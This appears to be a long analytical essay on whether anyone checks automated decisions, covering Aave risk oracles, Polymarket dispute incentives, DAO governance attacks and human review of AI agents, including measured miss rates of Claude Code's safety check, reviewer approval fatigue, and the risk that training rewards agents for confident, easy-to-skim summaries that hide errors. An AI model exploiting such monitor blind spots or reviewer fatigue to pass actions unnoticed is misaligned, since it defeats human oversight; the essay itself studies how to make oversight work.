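A validity proof wouldn't have helped either, because the program calculated the target as it was written to and the contract applied its limit exactly. Such a proof might have exposed an earlier fault in another Chaos Labs program, which set interest rates. LlamaRisk reported that in February this program had lowered a rate under stress when its published description said to raise it. Outsiders couldn't check the code. In May 2026, after Chaos Labs had left, Aave's token holders backed LlamaRisk's plan to let anyone verify which code had run.

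### The reply from those who want human judgement

Critics of relying on code argue that no set of rules can state everything the members want. Even Chaos Labs' *[ARFC-Addendum]: Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* let software raise Aave's deposit and borrowing caps by at most 30 per cent at a time, while people could raise them by 100 per cent, and it left markets under $5 million entirely to people. Gauntlet, which sells risk management, adds that markets can change character in a single block and that some relevant facts, such as the legal documents behind a loan, aren't on the blockchain.

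LlamaRisk drew a similar lesson from the accident and asked for the power to co-sign important updates. It also proposed that, before Aave approves a program, independent reviewers should work out the worst update its limits allow. This would be useful because the error could have been larger. If the contract had accepted the new date with the old rate of 1.1572, the ceiling would have been almost 6 per cent too low, about twice the actual error.

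But people had already missed a chance to prevent the accident. They had left the stored rate unchanged for more than a year, which is why the program needed such a large correction. LlamaRisk had supported the automation beforehand, and LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* described the method as designed to be a "safe enhancement". A co-signer would probably have caught the error only by running a check that software could have run.

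The case for human judgement is stronger when circumstances change. The theft from KelpDAO in April 2026 left Aave facing between $123 million and $230 million in bad debt, according to OpenZeppelin. Deposits then shrank until many caps were far above normal use. The code still enforced those caps, but they no longer suited the market, so *Risk Stewards* (2026), a proposal to Aave's members, recommended lowering them so that one large deposit couldn't create a new risk unnoticed.

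Members may also disagree about what the limits should be. EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) reported in November on a plan to freeze three tokens. In a forum post, someone signing as the founder of StakeWise, which issues one of the tokens, asked for a separate vote on it. That token made up just over half the affected collateral.

The power to change limits attracts thieves, as emergency powers do, but removing it would make mistakes permanent. After the faulty update in March, the 3 per cent rule stopped Chaos Labs' program from raising the stored rate again for three days, but people with separate powers corrected the price the same afternoon.

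## Does anyone actually watch?

Challenge windows, timelocks and emergency councils help only if somebody notices a problem in time. But checking takes time, and the decisions checked nearly always turn out to be correct.

### Why checking may not pay

Suppose a watcher spends c to check a decision and earns r if she catches a cheat, but nothing if the decision is honest. If a share q of decisions are dishonest, a check earns her q × r on average. It pays only when

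q × r > c, or equivalently q > c / r.

Suppose a check costs c and a successful dispute pays r. When the share of dishonest decisions is above c/r, watchers check everything, and the cheats lose their bonds and give up. When it is below c/r, watchers stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again. Economists call this an inspection game, and its only equilibrium is a cheating rate of c/r. If a check costs $5 and a successful dispute pays $250, as with a typical bond on Polymarket, 2 per cent of decisions will be dishonest.

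The cheat's bond doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose he gains G if nobody checks and loses a bond B if somebody does. He won't cheat if the chance of a check is above G / (G + B), so a larger bond mainly lets watchers check less. If G is $10,000, raising the bond from $750 to $10,000 cuts the rate of checking needed to deter him from 93 to 50 per cent. With r still at $250, cheating stays at 2 per cent of decisions, but the share of decisions that are both dishonest and unchecked rises from 0.14 to 1 per cent.

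A larger bond does help on UMA's oracle because a watcher who wins a dispute gets part of it, not because the cheat fears losing more. A $10,000 bond pays the watcher $4,875, which lowers the balance point to about 0.1 per cent.

The same calculation applies to honest mistakes, so checking a system pays less as the system becomes more accurate. If a bot gives one wrong answer in a thousand, a watcher who catches every mistake earns an average of 25 cents per check.

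Miners compete to add blocks to a blockchain, and *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) explains that a miner who skips verifying a time-consuming transaction can get ahead of the others. The network may then agree on a result that nobody has checked. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this problem the "verifier's dilemma". Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, told other developers that many Bitcoin miners were skipping verification, which had allowed invalid versions of the ledger to persist.

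Luu and colleagues proposed limiting such systems to tasks whose results take very little time to verify, which makes c small. Ed Felten, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, applied the inspection argument to rollups in 2019 and concluded that larger deposits would not solve the problem. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, a note on an Ethereum research forum, sums up his thinking: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

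### Leaving it to somebody else

Traders who would lose money from a wrong answer have a reason to check it even without a bounty, but each may hope that another trader will do it.

Suppose each of n people loses 100 if nobody checks, and checking costs 1. A person is indifferent between checking and staying away when the chance that nobody else checks is exactly 1 in 100. If everyone stays away with the same probability s, then sⁿ⁻¹ = 1/100, and the chance that nobody at all checks is

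sⁿ = (1/100)^(n / (n − 1)).

| Watchers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 0.95% |

This is the volunteer's dilemma. The case for open challenges assumed that each of 20 people had a fixed 20 per cent chance of noticing an error, so adding people always helped. In the dilemma, each person makes less effort as the crowd grows, and adding people slightly lowers the chance that anyone notices the error.

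With these numbers the harm is small, since somebody still checks more than 99 per cent of the time. The harm grows quickly if checking is expensive compared with what each person stands to lose. If checking costs 20 instead of 1, the chance that nobody checks is 4 per cent with two watchers and 17 per cent with ten. Many Polymarket traders are probably in this position or a worse one. Someone with $20 on the Astros would have had to risk a $750 bond to protect that bet.

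Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, reach a similar result for rollups. In their model, the risk of failure is lowest with the smallest workable number of validators. This conflicts with the advice to have as many participants as possible and rely on at least one being honest. A larger group is more likely to include someone honest, but each honest member has less reason to check.

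The dilemma also assumes that the watchers can't coordinate. If ten traders paid one of the group to check every answer, and that person did the work, they would do better than ten traders who each decided separately whether to check.

### Testing for attention

A system can also reward validators for checking results even when nobody cheats. Felten proposed "attention challenges", which randomly require validators to show that they have worked out a result. Mamageishvili and Felten develop the same remedy, and *Looking for Attention* describes a version that would run in Ethereum contracts.

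Suppose a check costs $5 and a validator who fails a test loses $5,000. Testing one decision in 1,000 is enough to make skipping the work as expensive, on average, as doing it (0.001 × $5,000 = $5). Unlike a bounty, this incentive doesn't weaken when cheating becomes rare.

A test of whether validators are watching has to require an answer that only someone who did the work would know, because a lazy validator could copy a published result. That is feasible on a rollup, where the computation produces long numbers that nobody can guess. It is much harder on Polymarket, where the answer is usually Yes or No and a lazy watcher can repeat whatever the proposer posted. Passing the test shows only that a validator's computer is running properly, and its owner may still be unwilling to put up thousands of ether for a dispute.

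### How often people object on Polymarket

Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes on Polymarket up to November 30, 2025, about 1 per cent of the 159,447 proposals. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, counted 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 proposals up to September 1, 2026, or about 0.2 per cent. If the two counts cover the same contracts, people disputed about 0.14 per cent of the proposals made in the nine months between the two dates.

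The dispute rate also differs between versions of the contract that connects the exchange to UMA's oracle. On an early version, V2, people disputed 711 of 27,831 first proposals. On V4, the newest in Nechepurenko's data, they disputed 144 of 55,132, about a tenth of the earlier rate. V4 uses the version of the oracle that can restrict proposing to approved addresses. The rate may have fallen because proposers were better, because watchers came to trust the approved list and stopped looking, or because the mix of questions changed.

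A few addresses propose most of the answers. In November 2025, V4 received 27,378 proposals from 89 addresses. The busiest address made 45 per cent of them, and the top five made 71 per cent. Disputes were spread more evenly, with 39 addresses raising 64 disputes and the busiest raising eight. One person can control several addresses, so there may be fewer people than addresses.

Reassuringly, disputes didn't depend on just one or two watchers. But hardly anyone seems to have disputed answers regularly, and low rewards may explain why. If all 64 disputes had succeeded at $250 each, the winners would have shared $16,000, or 58 cents for every proposal made that month. To earn $20 an hour from bounties, a watcher would have had to check each proposal in under two minutes, win every dispute and have no competitors.

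Some checks take longer because the rules can change. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications, which affected 1,350 questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, but 17 came after the first proposal and before any dispute or the end of the challenge window. In those cases, a watcher who had read the rules the day before could have judged the answer by an outdated version.

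The public record doesn't show how many of the disputes came from losing traders. Jia and colleagues found that 2,347 of 2,358 disputed markets had trades in the 24 hours after the dispute. This suggests that people dispute markets where others are active, but a dispute can also attract traders who want to bet on its result.

#### What a low number of disputes means

The count of 64 disputes doesn't show how many errors watchers missed. Proposers may have made 64 errors and watchers caught them all, or proposers may have made 640 and watchers caught a tenth. It is also possible that every proposal was right and 64 losing traders disputed them in the hope of a better outcome.

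Nechepurenko also compared first proposals with final results. In November 2025 they matched in 99.9 per cent of 27,102 settled cases on V4, with about 28 mismatches. The comparison excludes 276 of the month's proposals under rules for disputed, unsettled and incomplete cases, and he warns against reading the figure as an overall accuracy rate.

Like UMA's 99.8 per cent, the figure includes any errors that nobody disputed. It shows that few first answers were overturned, which would also be true if nobody had checked them.

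### Errors in plain view

Some failures of public monitoring are well documented because they were expensive. Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar token, suffered about $182 million in damage in April 2022. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), an ETH Zurich study of attacks on DAOs, reports that the attacker presented a proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but its code took the DAO's assets. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion in a flash loan, gained two-thirds of the votes and carried out the proposal at once. The proposal had been public for about a day, which was long enough for someone to read the code, but nobody could have reacted in time once the attacker had the loan.

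In May 2023, members of Tornado Cash looked at a proposal that harmed them and approved it. The attacker had copied a proposal they had accepted earlier, but added a function that let him delete the code after the vote and put new code in its place. To find that function, voters needed to compare the two programs line by line, and the similarity gave voters a reason to skip this. The attacker used the new code to withdraw the DAO's own tokens, and the study puts the damage at $2 million.

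The theft from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed for six days, although anyone could have seen on the blockchain that the money was missing. The operators found out when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Public logs outside blockchains can fail in the same way. Web browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a site is genuine, and issuers record certificates in public logs so that owners can spot any they didn't request. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian issuer, issued 12 certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs a widely used service there. Cloudflare monitors such logs but learnt of the certificates only in September 2025. It said its system had failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and that it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they produced too much noise. It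 found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

A public record may also be hard to read. For almost four months in 2021, a fault in Tally, a popular website for voting in DAOs, turned votes against a proposal into votes in favour. Every wrong vote was on the blockchain, but Feichtinger and colleagues explain that users couldn't easily understand the transactions they were signing. There is no evidence that the fault changed a result.

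#### The wider record of attacks on DAOs

The ETH Zurich study covers 28 incidents. It classifies 17 as successful attacks, seven as failed attacks, and four as apparent accidents or continuing weaknesses. In half of the 28, someone gained control of voting tokens, for example by buying or borrowing them. Nine exploited faults in code, and nine exploited the websites and habits that people rely on when they vote. Some incidents fall into more than one group.

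Few members take part in votes. Across the 26 DAOs studied, members voted with an average of only 5 per cent of all tokens. Many DAOs count only tokens that holders have assigned in advance to a delegate or to themselves, and even among these, only about 34 per cent were used to vote. The researchers found no DAO with a more reliable way to warn its members than social media and chat groups such as X, Telegram and Discord.

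Turnout is an imperfect measure of how many members are watching, since a member may read a harmless proposal and see no need to vote. Turnout matters more during an attack, when members have to outvote the attacker. At Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned investment project, an attacker bought tokens in November 2023 and proposed giving himself control of the remaining money. One of the founders called for help, and members narrowly voted the proposal down. The attacker had sold his tokens before the vote ended, so anyone could have cancelled the proposal without a vote, but nobody did.

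A second attacker tried the same thing six days later with more tokens, and this time the members couldn't outvote him. Their only defence was a proposal of their own that would have locked the money away for ever. He settled for about $10,000. People were watching both times, but that alone wasn't enough to stop the second attacker.

Monitoring can also stop an attack before it starts. In early 2022 someone borrowed a large number of MakerDAO's voting tokens, apparently to influence a vote, and returned them unused after others noticed. Feichtinger and colleagues found their incidents through news reports, papers, posts and conversations with experts, so they probably missed attacks that a watcher stopped quietly. Their count of 17 successful attacks and seven failed ones therefore doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed.

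### Why patrols work on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has relied on open monitoring for more than two decades without paying bounties. Volunteers follow a public list of recent edits, and anyone who finds vandalism can restore the earlier version of the article in seconds. They don't have to post a bond or be 75 per cent sure that a jury will agree with them. A volunteer who restores an article by mistake does little harm, because someone else can undo that too.

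Software makes many of the first checks. ClueBot NG, a program trained on examples of vandalism, reverses Wikipedia edits that it classes as damaging. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used its failures as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). The bot stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. During these outages, bad edits took almost twice as long to reverse. Editors reversed a smaller share of them while the bot was down, but eventually dealt with the rest.

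Human editors were therefore a real but slower second check. Wikipedia can tolerate the delay because a late correction still repairs the article, but a system with a deadline can't. Suppose watchers take 30 minutes on average to spot a wrong answer, with the same chance of spotting it in every minute. With a two-hour deadline, they would miss about 2 per cent of errors, or about 14 per cent if the average were an hour.

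Wikipedia's example is therefore most relevant to decisions that people can still reverse. A DAO that publishes a faulty document can correct it later, but one that pays a thief usually can't recover the money. A timelock delays some payments, which can give people a chance to stop them, but only until the delay ends.

### What software can watch

Software can make checking much cheaper. Shen and colleagues describe GPTScan, which uses a language model to look for faults in smart contracts. Each scan costs about one cent, and 1,000 lines of code take around 14 seconds. More than 90 per cent of its warnings about token contracts were correct. If checking a bet cost one cent and catching a cheat paid $250, the rate of cheating at which checking breaks even would fall from 2 per cent to 0.004 per cent.

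Automated monitors already look for thefts in progress, and one of them triggered the pause that protected Balancer's newer pools. Monitoring whether a DAO's decisions are carried out as its members intended is less developed. Shen and colleagues classified 855 projects and found none that reported using AI agents for this in live operation. Their survey covers projects with a traded token, so a DAO could be running its own monitor without appearing in it.

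Only ten of the 855 described agents that take part in governance. In most of the others that mentioned both agents and governance, the token gave its holders a vote, or the project set rules for what agents could do.

The public can also monitor the agents themselves. Since January 2026, a standard called ERC-8004 has let people register AI agents on Ethereum and other blockchains and leave feedback about them. By September it had 530,266 registrations and 505,567 pieces of feedback, but the feedback came from only 21,872 addresses. On BNB Chain, 29,626 entries came from 108 addresses, and on Gnosis every entry came from a single address. Because anyone can leave feedback cheaply, Shen and colleagues conclude that the entries are evidence only that a record exists, not that it is meaningful.

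#### The cost of false alarms

A watcher that is cheap to run can still be expensive if it often objects to correct decisions. V4 received 27,378 proposals in November 2025. Suppose that 55 of them, or 0.2 per cent, were wrong, and that an AI watcher catches 95 per cent of wrong answers and objects to 2 per cent of correct ones. The 2 per cent is a reasonable guess, since Kota's three models were wrong about that often even when they agreed and were confident.

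The watcher would raise 52 correct alarms and 546 false ones. Its owner could use them in two ways:

| | Dispute every alarm | Have a person check each alarm first |
|---|---|---|
| Won from 52 good disputes | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Bonds lost on false alarms | $409,500 | $0 |
| Cost of human checks at $5 each | $0 | $2,990 |
| Result | −$396,500 | +$10,010 |

These figures assume that the person makes no mistakes, that voters always decide correctly and that no other watcher raises the alarm first. They also leave out the cost of the software. Even so, they suggest a sensible division of work. A person would need to check 598 proposals instead of 27,378, which makes the job affordable. Without that person's check, the watcher could raise no more than 17 false alarms in the month and still break even.

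Wikipedia's volunteers made a similar choice with ClueBot NG, a bot that reverses vandalism. Its operators say they set it to reverse no more than about one good edit in 1,000, and that at this setting it catches roughly 40 per cent of vandalism. A looser setting would catch more but would annoy more honest contributors. They can let the bot miss the rest because human patrols check edits afterwards.

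False alarms also wear out the people who receive them, as Cloudflare's experience shows, and an attacker can cause them deliberately. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how someone could keep making and cancelling proposals until voters tire of paying a fee for each vote. An attacker could similarly flood a monitoring program with suspicious but harmless transactions, then steal the money once the program's owner began ignoring the alerts.

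### Testing the watchers with planted errors

Existing records could remove some of the uncertainty about Polymarket. Jia and colleagues matched 3,901 bets on basketball games to the recorded results to test whether market prices were accurate. Researchers could use the same data to count how many bets paid the wrong side. If they found none, the true error rate for such bets would probably be below 0.08 per cent. But basketball scores are easy to check, so the result might not apply to bets on wars or elections.

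Planting errors would test the watchers more directly. With the exchange's consent, a tester would propose wrong answers at random times in small and large markets, and record how many drew a dispute before the window closed. If nobody had disputed an answer by a few minutes before the deadline, she would dispute it herself to keep traders from losing money. The exchange would still have to compensate anyone who traded on the false answer in the meantime.

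A test could be useful with as few as 100 planted errors. If watchers caught 95 of them, their true detection rate would probably lie between 89 and 98 per cent. If they caught 300 out of 300, they would probably be missing fewer than 1 per cent. Planting 300 errors at $750 a bond would cost the tester $225,000. The successful disputer would get $250 of each bond and UMA would get $500, so the cost would fall to $75,000 if UMA returned its share.

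Planted errors could also solve the problem in the inspection game, because they give watchers something to catch even when everyone else is honest. If a check costs $5 and a catch pays $250, planting one error in every 50 proposals would cover a watcher's costs. For November's 27,378 proposals, the bounties would total about $137,000. If software cut the cost of a check to 50 cents, one error in 500 would be enough, and the bounties would fall to about $13,700.

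A DAO could run a cheaper version by publishing a harmless proposal whose code doesn't do what its description says, and seeing whether anyone points this out. An attacker has already run a similar test on Synthetify, a DAO on the Solana blockchain that had been inactive since December 2022. Over two months in 2023, he made more than 20 spam proposals, each open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. He then made another proposal containing hidden code to withdraw the DAO's money. It passed without opposition, and Synthetify lost $230,000.

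## Do human reviewers catch the errors that reach them?

Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a day and 10 of them are bad. An alarm flags 90 per cent of the bad decisions and 1 per cent of the good ones. Reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. Checking them at five minutes each takes 84 hours, a day's work for ten or eleven people. Each reviewer checks about 100 alerts and sees, on average, less than one real error.

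The alarm in this example is quite accurate. But good decisions outnumber bad ones by 10,000 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

### Fewer alerts or fewer misses

A designer can reduce reviewers' workload by making the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more bad decisions. Anthropic measured this trade-off in Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on a user's computer after a separate model has checked the riskier ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast version of this check blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. When a slower check re-examined the actions the fast one had blocked, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent, but misses rose to 17 per cent.

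The next table applies these rates to the same 100,000 decisions, as if every alert went to a person:

| Alarm | Alerts | Bad decisions flagged | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fast check | 8,508 | 9.3 of 10 | 709 |
| The example above | 1,009 | 9.0 of 10 | 84 |
| Anthropic's full check | 408 | 8.3 of 10 | 34 |

Using the fast check instead of the full one would take 675 more hours a day and flag about one more bad decision. That might be worthwhile if a bad decision could empty a treasury, but not if it settled a $20 bet. The 17 per cent figure is also uncertain. It comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

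All this assumes that reviewers recognise a bad decision when they see one.

### How often people miss errors

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

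The same thing happens with simpler problems. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they had programmed to be right on some questions and confidently wrong on others. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports on three experiments with more than 1,300 participants. Participants who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* puts their accuracy with wrong advice at about 31 per cent.

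On these figures, the chatbot improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625). So a company could correctly report that people do better with AI, even though they have become worse at noticing its mistakes, which is all a reviewer is there to do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of people supervising an AI agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

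People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The human check was nearly redundant because it and the automatic check mostly caught the same obvious cases.

The testers may have done worse than real users would, because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment and didn't know the study was about permissions. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it sells the automatic check and had decided to make it the default. But its data from real use also favours the automatic check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to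 work in, so some of this gap may reflect different users or riskier tasks.

People do better when the task is to evaluate the work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they caught and fixed only 28 of 71 defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

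These conditions favoured the reviewers in one way, because frequent errors gave them reason to be suspicious. Another two of the six tasks had a defect that the tests did reveal, so the agent's first attempt was wrong on four of the six. A reviewer who sees one real error in 100 alerts has much less reason to be suspicious.

Reviewers also catch few of the errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials in which medical journals sent reviewers a manuscript with planted errors. On average, the reviewers found two of eight errors in the first trial, about a third of ten in the second and 2.6 of nine in the third. They had no machine to defer to and knew that their job was to find faults. Short training courses helped only a little.

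### Approval fatigue

A person who approves hundreds of harmless requests gradually stops reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi discuss this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires attention and expertise, but people who let an agent do the work get less practice and become worse at judging the results.

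They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, and errors will become harder to spot.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise its actions as it works. The distinction is fair, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is still thin. It includes developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. The evidence for fatigue within a single session is stronger. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after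 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain all of this decline, since testers who clicked through without reading would have reached their fiftieth request sooner.

If fatigue is the main cause, a more sensitive alarm can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents in general, and Anthropic's figures can illustrate it. Suppose ten reviewers share each day's alerts, and each catches 17 per cent of the errors in her first 50 alerts and 5 per cent of those in later alerts.

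| Alarm | Alerts per reviewer | Bad decisions flagged | Bad decisions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fast check | 851 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| The example above | 101 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's full check | 41 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

The least sensitive alarm flags the fewest bad decisions, but reviewers using it stop nearly three times as many as reviewers using the most sensitive one. The calculation overstates the fast check's performance, because ten people working eight hours would have only 34 seconds for each of its alerts.

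Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but this does not by itself prove that they have stopped reading. If 99 per cent of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve even more. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, which is better evidence of how they review. Some of these rejections are surely matters of taste, but people seem to engage more with one question about the whole job than with a hundred questions about single commands. This suggests that a DAO's key-holders would do better to review a month's budget than to sign each payment separately.

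### Where review helps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites several systems in which people and agents working together outperformed agents alone. People in these systems could edit plans and take over the work, which is a larger role than approving or refusing. The paper also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

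Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary work than in experiments. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors had apparently not just adopted the chatbot's assessments. They had also examined the patients themselves, so they could check the assessments against what they found. The trial did not test whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

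A single alert reviewer can stop a harmful contribution. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026, a human reviewer at an open-source project refused one from an AI agent.

Even mediocre review can be worth paying for. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct grades. If reviewers of the 1,009 alerts performed equally well, the system would have three options:

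| Policy | Bad decisions let through | Good decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alerts | 10 | 0 |
| Let people judge each alert | 6 | 100 |
| Block everything flagged | 1 | 1,000 |

Suppose each bad decision costs $10,000 and each review costs $5. Human review is then the cheapest policy if wrongly blocking a good decision costs between about $62 and $345. Below that range, it is cheapest to block everything flagged, and above it, to ignore the alerts. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors, the range would widen to $26 to $670.

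In the table, reviewers let through five more bad decisions a day than blocking everything would, but they also release 900 good ones. In a system that can block automatically, reviewers mainly reduce the harm done by false alarms.

The token holders who vote on UMA's disputes have an easier job than someone working through a queue of alerts. Polymarket's V4 contract drew only about two disputes a day in November 2025, and someone had risked a bond to raise each one. Key-holders who sign every payment are at greater risk of approval fatigue.

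### What reviewers need

A reviewer who sees only the agent's own account can judge whether it is plausible but cannot verify it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge answers from an agent that browses the web. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error.

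Anthropic took the opposite approach with its automatic check. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. The check performed worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its commands.

Human reviewers could work in a similar way. Before signing a payment, a DAO's key-holder can simulate the transaction to see which balances change, instead of relying on the agent's description. Someone judging a bet can look up the score before reading the proposed answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, which also creates a record of how often the two differ.

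The time reviewers spend also matters, though it is hard to say how much. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so a slower reviewer wouldn't necessarily find twice as many errors. But if a proper check takes closer to 10.8 minutes, reviewing the 1,009 alerts would take 182 hours instead of 84.

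Reviewers must also be able to refuse an approval without suffering for it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward quick approvals and excluding reviewers who benefit from an approval. UMA's voters face a different pressure, because they are penalised for ending up in the minority. Some also stand to gain or lose money from the verdict, which is a problem of capture more than of competence.

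The most encouraging evidence is on feedback, which seems to help reviewers catch more errors. Once participants had finished three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them which of their solutions had failed. Participants caught 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the study had no comparison group without feedback. Shaw and Nave also found that people overrode wrong advice far more often when they were rewarded for accuracy and learnt the result of each answer immediately.

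The effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers need regular reminders that errors occur.

Decentralised systems are bad at giving reviewers this kind of feedback. A key-holder may never learn that a payment she approved went to the wrong supplier, and an UMA voter learns only whether she agreed with the majority. Planting errors and telling reviewers afterwards how many they caught could provide the missing feedback.

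### The legal duty to provide oversight

Governments often require human oversight without asking for evidence that it works. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies in 2022 and found that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. An agency can point to a human reviewer instead of showing that the software is sound. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

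Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and give the public a chance to scrutinise the case before adopting the algorithm. The experiments since 2022 mostly support his first point. His second is harder to test, but it applies easily to a DAO that reassures its members that there is "a human in the loop" but has never measured what its reviewers catch.

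Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the most prominent law on the subject, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether people can actually do it.

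The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as education and the administration of justice, and the later date covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the content of the duty has not changed for the Annex III uses.

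Many automated decisions in decentralised systems would fall outside Article 14 even then. Software that assesses a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but a program that changes the borrowing limits on a lending service probably doesn't. A script that only follows fixed rules may not legally be an AI system.

Where the Act does apply, it divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents strain this division even in ordinary companies, because so many parties contribute to what an agent does.

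A DAO can make it even harder to divide responsibility between provider and deployer. Suppose a company trains a model, an anonymous developer builds a payment agent on it, 3,000 token holders vote to let the agent pay suppliers, and validators around the world process its transactions. The developer might be the provider, if anyone can find them. The deployer might be all the token holders, only those who voted in favour, or nobody. Yet someone has to appoint the overseers and give them the power to stop the agent. If the DAO has a foundation or a company that signs contracts for it, a regulator could treat that body as the deployer. Otherwise the members could appoint overseers by vote, but if they didn't, it would be hard to say which of them had broken the law.

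### How to measure reviewers

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. An experiment on a live review queue would be more informative. As in the proposed test of Polymarket's watchers, testers would plant errors among the real cases and cancel any that the reviewers missed.

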